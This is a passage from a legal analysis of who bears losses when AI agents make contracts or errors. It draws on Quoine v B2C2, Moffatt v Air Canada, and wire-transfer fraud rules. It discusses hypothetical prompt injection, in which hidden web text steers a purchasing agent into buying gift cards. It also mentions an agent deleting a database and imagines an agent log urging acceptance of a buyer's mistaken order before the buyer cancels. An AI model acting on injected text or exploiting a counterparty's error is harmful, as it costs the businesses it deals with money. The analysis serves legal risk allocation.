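- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

An order for 4 million bearings probably satisfies the second condition, while an order for 40,000 doesn't. The first condition will be harder to apply because the result depends on what "the action" means. Every company that runs an AI agent can expect some mistakes, so if "the action" means any wrong order, the condition will almost never hold. If it means this particular order, nearly every serious malfunction will qualify. The guide favours the narrower meaning, since it refers to expectations of the particular action and mentions a suggestion that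 unexpected actions are those that would have led the party to refuse the contract or demand fundamentally different terms.

Suppose a prompt injection attack uses hidden text on a web page to make the manufacturer's agent buy $10,000 of gift cards. The guide seems to attribute the purchase to the manufacturer, because it lists interference by third parties among the problems that Article 8 covers. On that reading, the manufacturer can avoid being bound only if the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong. One could instead say that the outsider who planted the text used the agent to make the purchase.

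*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of model clauses for businesses from the European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms. The draft, dated May 28, did not yet have the institute's approval. Companies could put such clauses into their contracts without waiting for legislation. In 2025 the institute also adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumers. In Britain, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement relies mostly on existing law. In the United States, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act could give certain large platforms better evidence when a customer denies having approved an order.

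### Trades at 250 times the market price

The most detailed judgment on a contract that software made by mistake is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies. B2C2, an English company, traded there with its own software. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer obtain prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders.
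2. Quoine's program had supplied about 98% of the orders that keep the exchange active, so there were soon very few offers left.
3. On April 19, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.
4. The best available price came from B2C2's software, which offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each. The market price was about 0.04.

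B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described filled orders as irreversible. In a risk statement on its website, Quoine had reserved the power to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price.

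Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at either company knew about these trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

Four of the five judges focused on what the programmer knew and intended. Both sides' software was deterministic, which the court took to mean that it always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop its own responses. The court asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and had set out to exploit this. It would also consider anything the programmer or the person running the software learned before the trade.

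Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who programmed its software, had put in the price of 10 bitcoin so that the software would always have a number to work with, even when the exchange had no useful offers, and so that B2C2 would be safe if a trade took place in such conditions. The trial judge found that he had not planned to profit from other people's mistakes. The majority also decided that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances and not about the terms. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

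Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed the reversal. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer easy, because when Boonen saw the trades the next morning he e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not agree to accept every result of an obvious breakdown. He would have made the contracts voidable, meaning valid until a party cancels them, so that a court could protect any innocent buyer who had since received the bitcoin.

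The majority thought the e-mail irrelevant because Boonen wrote it after the trades. They also stressed that the parties had chosen automated trading without bargaining for a right to review the results. Mance replied that people could also provide for most other mistakes in their contracts, and the law helps them even when they don't.

Mance had the better argument on these facts. B2C2 gained an enormous windfall from an error that it recognised at once, and nobody suggested that giving the money back would harm it or anyone else. The majority's rule is more predictable, which is valuable on an exchange where people trade again within seconds, but less valuable to a supplier of bearings, which has less need to trade that fast.

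### Does the reasoning work for AI agents?

The part about forming contracts should carry over fairly easily. The majority relied on a 2007 English case in which an insurer was bound by policies that software issued automatically, even before the insurer knew of them. A company that lets an AI agent order goods has similarly chosen to let software make contracts for it.

The majority qualified this, however, by saying that the parties had agreed to abide by their software at least while it acted within "the ambit of their programmed parameters". B2C2's price was a number that somebody had typed in. An AI agent may have a firm spending limit set in ordinary code, but most of its instructions are in plain language, and it decides how to follow them. If the manufacturer tells its agent to buy "only what we need" and it buys twice as much, courts could reasonably disagree about whether the agent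 stayed within its parameters.

Looking for a programmer is much less useful. For the pump manufacturer's agent, the programmer might be an engineer at the model developer, someone at the agent provider, or the employee who wrote the instructions, but none of them chose the number 40,000. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop on this point, particularly where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

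Asking whether an AI agent is technically deterministic would not help. Engineers can sometimes configure a model to give the same answer each time, but that doesn't mean anyone foresaw the answer. The programmer's state of mind was useful in *Quoine* because a human had chosen what the software would do.

An AI agent can also detect a mistake that no human knows about. Suppose a supplier uses an agent to process orders, and the agent's log contains the words "quantity probably an error, accept before the buyer cancels". The majority's test depends on what a person knew, so a court applying it might find that the supplier had no knowledge of the mistake. A company would then be better off leaving its agent unsupervised than having an employee read the log.

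Mance's test avoids this because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have realised. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law and the American rule on mistake also avoid it, because both can apply when the other side should have known. All three are better models for disputes about AI agents than the majority's approach.

The problem may be greatest in England. The Singapore Court of Appeal concluded that, on balance, English courts do not seem to have Singapore courts' broader power to set aside a contract for one party's mistake. An English claimant would probably have to show that the other side actually knew of a mistake about a term. Courts can infer such knowledge when a person deliberately ignores the obvious, but they have not yet explained how this works for software.

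### Should the deploying company always be bound?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot said that the customer, Jake Moffatt, could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and apply for a reduced bereavement fare later, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

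The case concerned careless advice and did not decide whether the chatbot could make a contract. The ruling is narrow, as TinyFish observes, but it is still a warning to any company that hopes to blame its software. It does not settle what should happen when the software acts on an outsider's instructions or when the other side can see that something has gone wrong. There are three main views on this.

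**Strict attribution** treats whatever the agent does as the deploying company's act. TinyFish reports that the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin take the strictest position. They argue that contract law depends on what a party appears to agree to, so a company that sends an agent to make contracts cannot plead ignorance of what the agent did. There is also a practical argument that the supplier sees only an order, while the manufacturer chooses the agent, sets its limits and has a contract with its provider. Making the manufacturer pay for mistakes gives it a reason to prevent them.

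**Limits of authority.** Others would treat the software much like a human agent, whose acts bind a company only if they fall within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Software is not an agent in law, so the rule would apply by analogy. One advantage is that it rewards companies that disclose their limits. If the supplier can read a signed permission for 25,000 bearings, it has no good reason to accept an order for 40,000. A secret limit would not protect the manufacturer, just as Edison's company could not rely on its private instructions about singers' pay.

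The analogy to a human agent is imperfect. A human agent who exceeds their authority can often be made to compensate the supplier, but software has no money. Under a rule that excuses the manufacturer, the supplier therefore bears the whole loss unless the agent provider covers it.

**Attribution with defences.** According to TinyFish's brief account, a working group proposed a compromise in a 1999 memorandum to the drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. It would have treated an agent's operations as the user's acts but allowed defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final Act does not list these defences and leaves these matters to the general law. The proposal is attractive because there seems little reason to make a company pay for an order that a criminal tricked its software into placing.

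The defence for unpredictable operation would be far too broad today. AI agents are designed to choose their own steps, so a manufacturer could describe almost any order it regretted as unpredictable. The manufacturer would also hold most of the evidence, so the supplier would struggle to prove otherwise.

The views lead to different results when the supplier had no reason to suspect a problem:

| What happened | Strict attribution | Limits of authority | Attribution with defences |
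|---|---|---|---|
| A manager typed 5,000 instead of 500 | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| The agent ignored its instructions | Binding | Binding unless the supplier could see the limit | Possibly not binding |
| Hidden text on a web page took over the agent | Binding | Binding if the order looked authorised | Not binding if the company proves it |
| A thief used a stolen key without the agent | Probably not binding | Usually not binding | Not binding |

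Strict attribution is the best starting point when the agent itself makes a mistake, provided that the manufacturer can avoid being bound if the supplier knew or should have known of the mistake. This gives the supplier a reason to question absurd orders and the manufacturer a reason to set sensible limits. It is also consistent with what the American drafters wrote about tools, and close to the UNCITRAL Model Law with Article 8 included. The rule also works with disclosed limits, because a supplier that has read the limit should know when an order exceeds it.

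It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when hidden text hijacks the agent. The manufacturer decides what its agent may read and buy, which is a reason to make the manufacturer pay. But the hidden text may have been on the supplier's own website, in a product description that the supplier never checked. If the supplier planted the text, it committed fraud and should not be able to enforce the order. If both companies are innocent, it makes more sense to ask which one failed to carry out the security checks they had agreed on. American law already divides losses between banks and their business customers in roughly this way.

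## Allocating losses from unauthorised acts by the rules banks use

Suppose a thief copies the pump manufacturer's key and orders $40,000 of bearings for delivery to a rented warehouse. The supplier accepted a valid key, but the manufacturer never authorised the order. Banks have faced the same problem with electronic payments since the 1970s. Under the rules lawmakers eventually wrote, the bank generally bears the loss if its security check was poor or it did not follow the check. Otherwise, the customer often bears the loss, especially when the thief got in through the customer's own systems.

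These rules apply directly when a company's AI agent tells the company's bank to send a wire transfer, but they do not apply to an order for bearings or a command to delete a database. Two companies can still write similar rules into a contract, and a court without a closer precedent might reason by analogy from them.

### How a payment message works

To pay a foreign supplier, the manufacturer sends its bank a payment order, which is an unconditional instruction to pay a fixed sum. The bank debits the manufacturer's account and sends its own order to the next bank, and so on until the supplier's bank credits the supplier. The banks settle by adjusting accounts they hold with each other or with a central bank, so no money travels with the orders.

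Many cross-border payment orders travel over SWIFT, a messaging network that does not hold or move money. According to SWIFT, 239 banks from 15 countries set it up in 1973, and it began replacing telex in 1977. A bank that receives a message with the correct codes cannot see who typed it, just as the supplier cannot see who is using the manufacturer's key.

For years it was hard to predict who would pay for a false message. Tallackson and Vallejo (1986), in *International Commercial Wire Transfers*, found that no coherent body of American law governed wire transfers between businesses. In one case they discuss, Bradford Trust, which handled a money-market fund's accounts, acted on a forged letter and had $800,000 of an investor's money wired to a Houston bank. The transfer named the investor but gave the account number of a coin dealer, who received the money and shipped coins and bullion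 to the buyers. The trial judge split the loss equally between Bradford and the Houston bank, but an appeal court put all of it on Bradford. Companies can't easily insure against such losses when they don't know who will bear them until an appeal is decided.

SWIFT's directors made an early attempt at clearer rules in February 1979, according to Ambrosia's *New SWIFT Rules on the Liability of Financial Institutions for Interest Losses* (1980). The rules covered interest lost through delay, not fraud. Santa Lucia's *Exchange Losses from International Electronic Funds Transfers* (1988) lists the duties. The sending bank was responsible if SWIFT had not acknowledged its message, and the receiving bank if it failed to reconcile the sequence numbers of incoming messages. SWIFT was responsible if it acknowledged a message but neither delivered it nor reported it as undelivered. SWIFT considered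 only losses above 100,000 Belgian francs and budgeted 20 million francs a year for all claims.

Santa Lucia objected that SWIFT judged claims against itself and that some of the duties were vague. But most of the duties left records, which made it easier to find out whose step had failed. A supplier and a manufacturer could similarly agree what the agent must do when no acknowledgement arrives, so that it doesn't just reorder.

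### The United Nations rule, question by question

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, adopted a Model Law on International Credit Transfers in 1992. Article 5 of the text, UNCITRAL (1994), determines when a customer must pay for an order sent in its name:

1. **Did the customer, or someone with authority to bind it, issue the order?** If so, the customer pays. Other law determines who had authority.
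2. **If not, had the two sides agreed on a commercially reasonable check, and did the bank follow it?** If not, the bank bears the loss. Merely comparing signatures does not count as such a check.
3. **If the bank did follow such a check, can the customer prove that an outsider was responsible?** An outsider is anyone except a present or former employee, or a person whose relationship with the customer gave them access to the check. If the customer proves this, the loss goes back to the bank.
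4. **Can the bank prove that the outsider gained access to the check through the customer's fault?** If so, the customer pays after all.

The UNCITRAL secretariat's note explains the reasons. Banks usually decide which checks to offer, so they should bear the loss when a check is inadequate, and they cannot avoid this by contract. When a bank properly follows a good check, it cannot distinguish a thief from the customer. The secretariat also thought that in such cases the customer's fault had probably allowed the thief to learn how to pass the check.

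Whether a security check is commercially reasonable depends partly on the available technology and on its cost compared with the risk. An API key alone might be adequate for orders of $200 but not for orders of $200,000, and a check that was adequate five years ago may not be now.

The burden of proof can decide the case when nobody knows how a thief got the key. If the manufacturer can prove that an outsider used it, the other side has to prove the manufacturer's fault, which is difficult without the manufacturer's records. If the manufacturer can't rule out that its own staff used the key, it pays for the loss.

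Article 5 also has a rule for errors. A customer is normally bound by the order as the bank received it. But if the customer and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and that procedure revealed or would have revealed the mistake, a customer that ordered too large a payment owes only the amount it intended.

Suppose the supplier had promised to query any order above 25,000 bearings but failed to query one for 40,000. If the manufacturer had meant to order 20,000, a similar rule would make it pay for only 20,000. This seems fairer than the error rule for ordinary electronic contracts, which can release the buyer from the whole order.

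### How American law differs

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs wire transfers between businesses and banks. Section 202 begins with the same questions about authority and an agreed security procedure, and also requires the bank to have acted in good faith.

The judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable. Under the statute, as quoted in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), the judge must consider the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available.

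The law also treats a procedure as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable alternative and agreed in writing to accept the consequences. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a Missouri company had declined a system that required a second employee to approve each transfer. Thieves took $440,000, and a federal appeals court held that the company had to bear the loss. A deploying company could face the same argument if its contract with the host uses these rules and it refuses human approval for large orders because that would slow its agent down.

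The American exception for outsiders is narrower than UNCITRAL's. Under section 203, the customer must prove that the order was not caused, even indirectly, by anyone who:

- had ever had duties concerning its payments or the security procedure;
- had obtained access to its transmitting facilities; or
- had obtained information that helped to defeat the procedure from a source the customer controlled.

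Under the American rule, it does not matter whether the customer was careless. If a thief breaks into the manufacturer's well-protected server and copies the credentials, the manufacturer will probably bear the loss under that rule but has a good chance of avoiding it under the UNCITRAL rule.

When the bank bears the loss, section 204 requires it to refund the money with interest. A customer that carelessly fails to report the problem within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after notice of the payment, loses the interest but not the refund. Under section 505, a customer that does not object within a year loses the refund too. Section 205 limits some erroneous orders to the intended amount, much like UNCITRAL's rule.

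New York changed its version of these rules on June 3, 2026. A bank must now respect any restriction on accepting orders that is "evidenced by a record", whereas the old text required the restriction to be in writing. The bank must also show that it met its own obligations under the security procedure, which makes it clearer that it need not prove the customer met theirs.

These changes could help companies that use agents. The manufacturer can send its bank an electronic instruction to refuse any order above $25,000 from its purchasing agent. The instruction must reach the bank in time for it to act and must not contradict its agreement with the manufacturer. If the bank ignores such an instruction, it can't rely on the security procedure to make the manufacturer pay for an unauthorised order.

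New York took this wording from national amendments to the code, which also provide that requiring orders to come from a known e-mail address, network address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure. By that standard, a host that recognises an agent only by its network address has no security procedure.

### Patco and the warnings nobody read

Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. It paid its staff on Fridays, always from computers in its own office, and never sent more than $36,634.74 at a time. In May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions made six withdrawals totalling $588,851. The bank recovered or blocked $243,407, leaving a loss of $345,444.

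Patco's bank, Ocean Bank, had software that scored the risk of each transaction from 0 to 1,000, but nobody at the bank was monitoring the scores. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214. The first five thefts scored between 563 and 790, and the software labelled the device used for the first as "very high risk".

A score above 750 triggered the security questions, but since June 2008 the bank had asked those questions for every transaction above $1, so a high score had no additional effect. Asking them so often also made the questions less secure, because a program that secretly recorded keystrokes could capture the answers whenever Patco paid its staff.

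In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable. The court stressed the combination of failures. The bank had increased the risk of fraud, had received warnings that fraud was probably taking place, and had neither reviewed the payments nor told Patco about them. It had also used the same $1 threshold for all its customers, although the statute requires banks to consider each customer's circumstances. According to Proskauer's *Door to Increased Liability for Banks Opened by U.S. Court of Appeals*, this was the first time a federal appeals court had rejected a bank's claim that its procedure was commercially reasonable.

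If a supplier's software flags an order as ten times the usual size and the supplier ships the goods anyway, it would be in much the same position as Ocean Bank. Buying a monitoring tool and ignoring it may even weaken the supplier's case, because the tool's records show that the supplier was warned.

Patco had not yet won, because the court left open what duties a customer has when the bank's procedure is inadequate. The parties also disagreed about how the thieves got the password. Patco had run a virus scan that found a remnant of malicious software but deleted the key needed to find out what the software might have captured. A company whose agent misbehaves should therefore copy the agent's logs, settings and memory before anyone tries to repair it. The bank later settled, paying Patco's loss and about $45,000 in interest.

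The First Circuit also dismissed Patco's negligence claim, because Article 4A already sets the standard of care, but let a breach of contract claim continue. Companies that want more protection than Article 4A provides should therefore put it in their agreement.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On February 4, 2016, hackers logged in to SWIFT at Bangladesh's central bank and sent 36 payment orders for nearly $1 billion, according to allegations recited in the New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023). The orders went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept some of its reserves. About $101 million left the account. A bank in Sri Lanka returned the $20 million it had received, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). The other $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal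 Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila, and by August 2016 Bangladesh had recovered only about $18 million of it, according to Fortune (2016).

If the New York Fed's check was reasonable and the Fed followed it, Article 4A would probably put the loss on Bangladesh Bank, because the hackers had got into Bangladesh Bank's own system for sending payments. No court has decided this. Bangladesh Bank is suing RCBC and several individuals, not the New York Fed.

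Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC staff set up fictitious accounts for the thieves and that managers lifted a hold on those accounts after about 45 minutes. It also says its messages asking RCBC to stop the payments went unread over a holiday weekend because RCBC had logged out of SWIFT. RCBC blames Bangladesh Bank for the theft, according to Fortune's *Philippines Bank Says No Role in Heist, Bangladesh Bank Is Responsible* (2016).

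The litigation has been slow. In January 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the case. In February 2024 an appeal court removed the claims for conversion (wrongful taking of property) but let the case continue (Inquirer, *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist*, 2024). RCBC also failed to move the case out of New York (InsiderPH, *RCBC appeal denied*). In April 2026 the two sides were still filing motions about evidence, and the judge was deciding which documents to keep secret (New York Supreme Court, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026).

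In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the $81 million confiscated from RCBC. The report of Bangladesh's own criminal investigation was postponed for the hundredth time in November 2026, according to bdnews24.com (2026).

Even a clear rule about who bears a loss does little to recover the money from whoever received it. When a company's agent has placed a fraudulent order, being able to reach someone at the host by phone, even on a Sunday, may help the company more than a good legal claim.

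SWIFT responded to the theft by starting its Customer Security Programme in 2016. The programme requires users to protect their systems, for example by separating payment computers from the office network and using more than one factor to log in. Users must confirm every year that they comply, backed by an independent assessment, and they can ask to see each other's results. Before issuing credentials to an agent, a host could similarly require the deploying company to show how it will protect them.

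### When a customer appoints someone else to send orders

Many companies do not connect to SWIFT themselves. HSBC Innovation Banking's *SWIFT Services Additional Conditions* (2024) lets a business customer in Britain appoint a partner, service provider or other agent to send messages for it. The bank tells the customer, "We'll treat any messages we receive from them as authorised by you". It makes no additional checks on an authenticated payment order. A customer that withdraws an agent's permission must tell the bank promptly.

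The agents in these terms are SWIFT members or authorised service companies, not AI programs. But a host may well want the same clause for an agent provider, so that it doesn't have to investigate whether the provider or its software followed the customer's instructions.

A deploying company should be cautious about accepting this way of allocating losses. A SWIFT service company handles messages in a standard format under SWIFT's security rules, whereas an AI agent may decide what to order. The company should at least insist on a spending limit and a deadline, such as one hour after notice, for the host to stop accepting the agent's orders.

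Under Article 4A, an American bank could not use such a clause to make a customer pay for unauthorised orders after an inadequate check. British rules on payment services also protect customers against unauthorised payments, but larger businesses can agree to give up several of those protections.

### Three ways an AI agent could cause the loss

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier write one of these systems into their contract, with the supplier in the bank's place. Suppose also that the check they agree on is commercially reasonable and that the supplier follows it.

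| | UNCITRAL's rule | The American rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its instructions | Manufacturer pays | Manufacturer pays |
| Hidden text steers the agent | Supplier bears the loss unless it proves the manufacturer's fault | Manufacturer probably pays |
| A thief uses a stolen token | Supplier bears the loss unless it proves the manufacturer's fault | Manufacturer pays if the token came from a source it controlled |

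**The agent exceeds its instructions.** A manager tells the agent to buy 20,000 bearings, and it buys 40,000. The agent is the manufacturer's tool, so the order is probably the manufacturer's own act. Even if a court found that nobody had authorised the order, the manufacturer would probably still bear the loss, because the key passed the check and no outsider was involved. Its best defences are an agreed error check that the supplier skipped and a limit that the supplier knew about. Without either, it is fair for the manufacturer to pay, because only the manufacturer could have known that the agent was disobeying.

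The deletion of PocketOS's database is another such case, because the token was genuine and no thief was involved. Under either rule, PocketOS would probably bear the loss unless it could show that accepting such a token was not a commercially reasonable check for an immediate, irreversible deletion.

In the earlier example, hidden text on a web page led the manufacturer's agent to buy $10,000 of gift cards. The manufacturer would say that it never authorised the order. The supplier would reply that the manufacturer's own tool placed it, which would settle the dispute at the first question. If a court accepts that the outsider behind the hidden text was responsible, UNCITRAL's exception helps the manufacturer.

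The supplier must then prove that the outsider gained access to the check through the manufacturer's fault. This wording fits badly, because the outsider never learned the key and only caused the agent to use it. If a court reads the wording broadly enough to cover that, the dispute will be about precautions. A company looks careless if it lets an agent with a $50,000 budget read any web page and buy without approval, but has a much better case if it used narrow permissions and a low spending limit.

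Under the American rule, precautions would matter less. An outsider who can make the agent send an order has arguably obtained access to the manufacturer's transmitting facilities, so the manufacturer would pay even if it had been careful. UNCITRAL's approach is better here because it gives companies a reason to protect their agents.

Neither rule takes account of who controlled the page where the hidden text appeared. A bank's website does not normally contain text from strangers that a customer's computer might follow as instructions, but a supplier's website can, for example in product reviews. The contract should put the loss on the supplier if the text was on its site and reasonable screening would have removed it.

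The supplier also cannot assume its check was good enough. If a pump manufacturer that has only bought bearings suddenly orders gift cards, a judge who follows *Patco* might ask why the supplier did not question the order.

**A thief uses a stolen token.** The loss is hard to allocate when the thief takes the token from an agent provider, as in the Salesloft Drift theft. Under the American rule, the manufacturer would argue that it did not control the provider's servers, and the supplier would answer that the manufacturer chose to keep its token there. It is unclear whether the provider's carelessness counts as the manufacturer's fault under UNCITRAL's rule.

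The simplest solution is for the contract to treat a credential held by the provider as if the manufacturer held it. The manufacturer chose the provider and can demand compensation from it, while the supplier may have no contract with the provider. If the credential leaked from the supplier's logs, the supplier should bear the loss.

The supplier might also lose on the earlier question of whether the check was reasonable. Accepting a bare token for large orders will become harder to defend as more companies tie their tokens to private keys.

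### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A payment order contains little more than an amount, a payee and perhaps a date, so a bank can compare it with the customer's previous payments. An agent inside another company's system can change prices, rewrite records or delete files, and the host often cannot tell whether an unusual command is a mistake. A large deletion, for example, might be an accident or a planned clean-up.

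A refund with interest corrects most wrong payments, but it does not restore a database that an AI agent has deleted. In *Evra v. Swiss Bank*, which Tallackson and Vallejo discuss, a bank mishandled a message about a $27,000 payment for the hire of a ship. The shipowner then cancelled the contract, which was very favourable to the company hiring the ship. A trial court awarded about $2.1 million, mostly for lost profits, but an appeal court reversed the award. Under Article 4A, a customer can recover such consequential losses only if the bank has expressly agreed to cover them. If a contract about an AI agent copies the bank rules without changing this one, it will leave out what may be the largest part of the loss.

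Bank regulators also help define a reasonable check. In 2005, American regulators advised banks that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions. Ocean Bank used this guidance to choose its system, and the First Circuit discussed the guidance in detail. No regulator tells a bearings supplier how to check an AI agent, and NIST has not yet issued its standard for identifying agents. For now, the words "commercially reasonable" give a supplier little guidance unless the contract lists the checks.

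The bank rules also assume that the receiving side chooses the security check. A small supplier may have to use whatever system a large manufacturer demands, and it then makes less sense for the supplier to bear the loss when that system is weak. The supplier is also less able than a bank to spread a large loss across millions of transactions. A contract can instead make whichever company insisted on the check responsible for its quality.

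### European banks that must let outsiders in

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, covers intermediaries that the bank did not choose, which the older bank rules largely ignored. If a customer consents, their bank must let a licensed payment company start payments from an account that is accessible online. The bank cannot require a contract with that company first, and it can refuse access only for objective, documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use.

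In return, the payment company must identify itself to the bank each time it starts a payment and must hold insurance or a comparable guarantee. If a customer reports an unauthorised payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, even if the payment company caused it. The bank can then recover the money from the payment company if that company was responsible. The payment company has to prove that its part of the transaction worked properly.

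Suppose €8,000 leaves a customer's account because of a fault at the payment company. The bank refunds the customer and recovers the money from the payment company. The customer does not have to work out whether the bank or the payment company made the mistake. If a thief used stolen credentials, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Proof that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily show that the customer authorised the payment.

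The directive is probably the best existing model for AI agents that enter systems against the host's wishes. Amazon and Perplexity are in dispute over whether a customer's consent is enough to allow an agent in. The directive settles that question for bank accounts and specifies who pays for losses. But its answer depends on licences, insurance and supervision, none of which currently exists for shopping agents in general. Giving agents the same right of access without those safeguards would leave hosts with much of the risk.

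The directive can also apply to AI agents directly, because a company whose agent starts payments from other people's accounts may need a licence. Online payments normally require the customer to approve the amount and the payee using at least two factors, such as a password and a phone, so an agent often can't complete a payment alone. Businesses can agree to different rules on proof and on how much of a loss the customer bears. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on replacement rules in November 2025, so companies will need to check which text applies.

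### American consumers who let an agent pay

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, not Article 4A, covers consumers' electronic transfers. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers. After that, liability can rise to $500. If the consumer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that lists it, they can be liable without limit for later unauthorised transfers. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and carelessness does not reduce the consumer's protection.

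It is much less clear that the Act helps a consumer whose own AI agent makes a bad purchase. A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If the agent is a tool, the consumer started the transfer. If the agent provider started it, the bank can point to an exception for anyone the consumer gave the card or password to. That exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

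A shopper whose agent spends $250 on running shoes despite a $100 limit therefore probably has no claim against the bank under this Act. Switching off the agent may not prevent further losses, so the shopper should also tell the bank that the provider no longer has permission to make payments.

The consumer has a better argument if hidden text on a web page made the agent send money to a thief. Under the official commentary on the Act, a transfer is unauthorised when a thief obtained the card or password through fraud or robbery. A thief who controls the agent achieves much the same result without learning the password. The bank could still reply that the consumer had given the agent the access it used.

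Credit cards have a separate $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use, but it does not apply if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. Giving an agent a card number may create apparent authority, at least for ordinary purchases. The limit can also protect companies, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can require the company to accept more liability. A company that gives its agent a card should check the card agreement for this requirement. It should also use a separate card number with a low spending limit, so that it can cancel the number without disrupting its other payments.

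## Assigning liability for damage outside the contract

Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent corrupts the supplier's stock records while placing an order. The supplier can claim under its contract with the manufacturer. But the supplier also sells bearings to a wind-turbine maker, whose delivery arrives a week late, stopping its assembly line and costing it $300,000. The turbine maker has no contract with the manufacturer, the agent provider or the developer of the AI model inside the agent, so it would have to sue them in tort. It would probably lose in most American states, even if it proved that one of them had been careless, because the mistake cost it money without injuring anyone or damaging its property.

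### Losses that are only financial

American courts generally don't award damages in negligence for a purely economic loss. In 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles began to leak, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company, but the California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that they could not recover their lost income. Courts worry that one careless act could otherwise lead to an endless series of claims, from one business, then its customers, then their customers.

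The same court made an exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979). It let an airport restaurant sue a builder who had taken too long to renovate its premises, although the builder's contract was with the county that owned the airport. The work was meant to benefit that restaurant in particular. A rental business that lost bookings in the PocketOS outage would struggle to use this exception against Cursor, which sells a general coding tool. It would have a better argument against a provider that had built an agent specifically to manage its bookings.

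English law makes a similar distinction. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on the further batches it could have made while the power was off.

It is unclear whether deleting data counts as property damage, and American courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage in 2000, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data is not tangible property. This matters most to a host that has no contract with the deploying company. The host can claim the cost of restoring its records if they count as property. Otherwise, it may have to rely on computer-access law or prove that somebody intentionally interfered with its servers.

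The turbine maker's best claim is usually against the supplier, under the contract between them. The supplier can then claim against the manufacturer, and the manufacturer against its agent provider. But if the supplier's contract caps its liability, the turbine maker may bear most of the loss, however careless the manufacturer was.

### What a claimant has to prove

Some mistakes damage property. For example, a logistics company's agent might enter the wrong temperature in a cold store's control system and spoil $80,000 of vaccines that belong to another customer. To win a negligence claim, the owner of the vaccines must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused foreseeable damage. For a product liability claim, it must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The owner could also argue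 that the agent's act counts as the logistics company's own, just as the law holds an employer responsible for an employee's careless mistake at work.

| Defendant | Negligence | Product liability | The agent's act as the company's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying company | It gave the agent too much access or supervised it poorly | It built the agent or substantially changed it, and the agent was defective | The agent was doing the company's work. Arguable in the US, but generally not in England |
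| Agent provider | It designed, tested or monitored the agent carelessly | The agent was defective | The provider itself carried out a task its customer had delegated |
| Model developer | It ignored a foreseeable danger in the model | The model was a defective product or component | Very difficult, because the developer did not set the task |
| Host | It failed to take reasonable precautions against dangerous commands | Its own software was defective | Only if the agent was working for the host |

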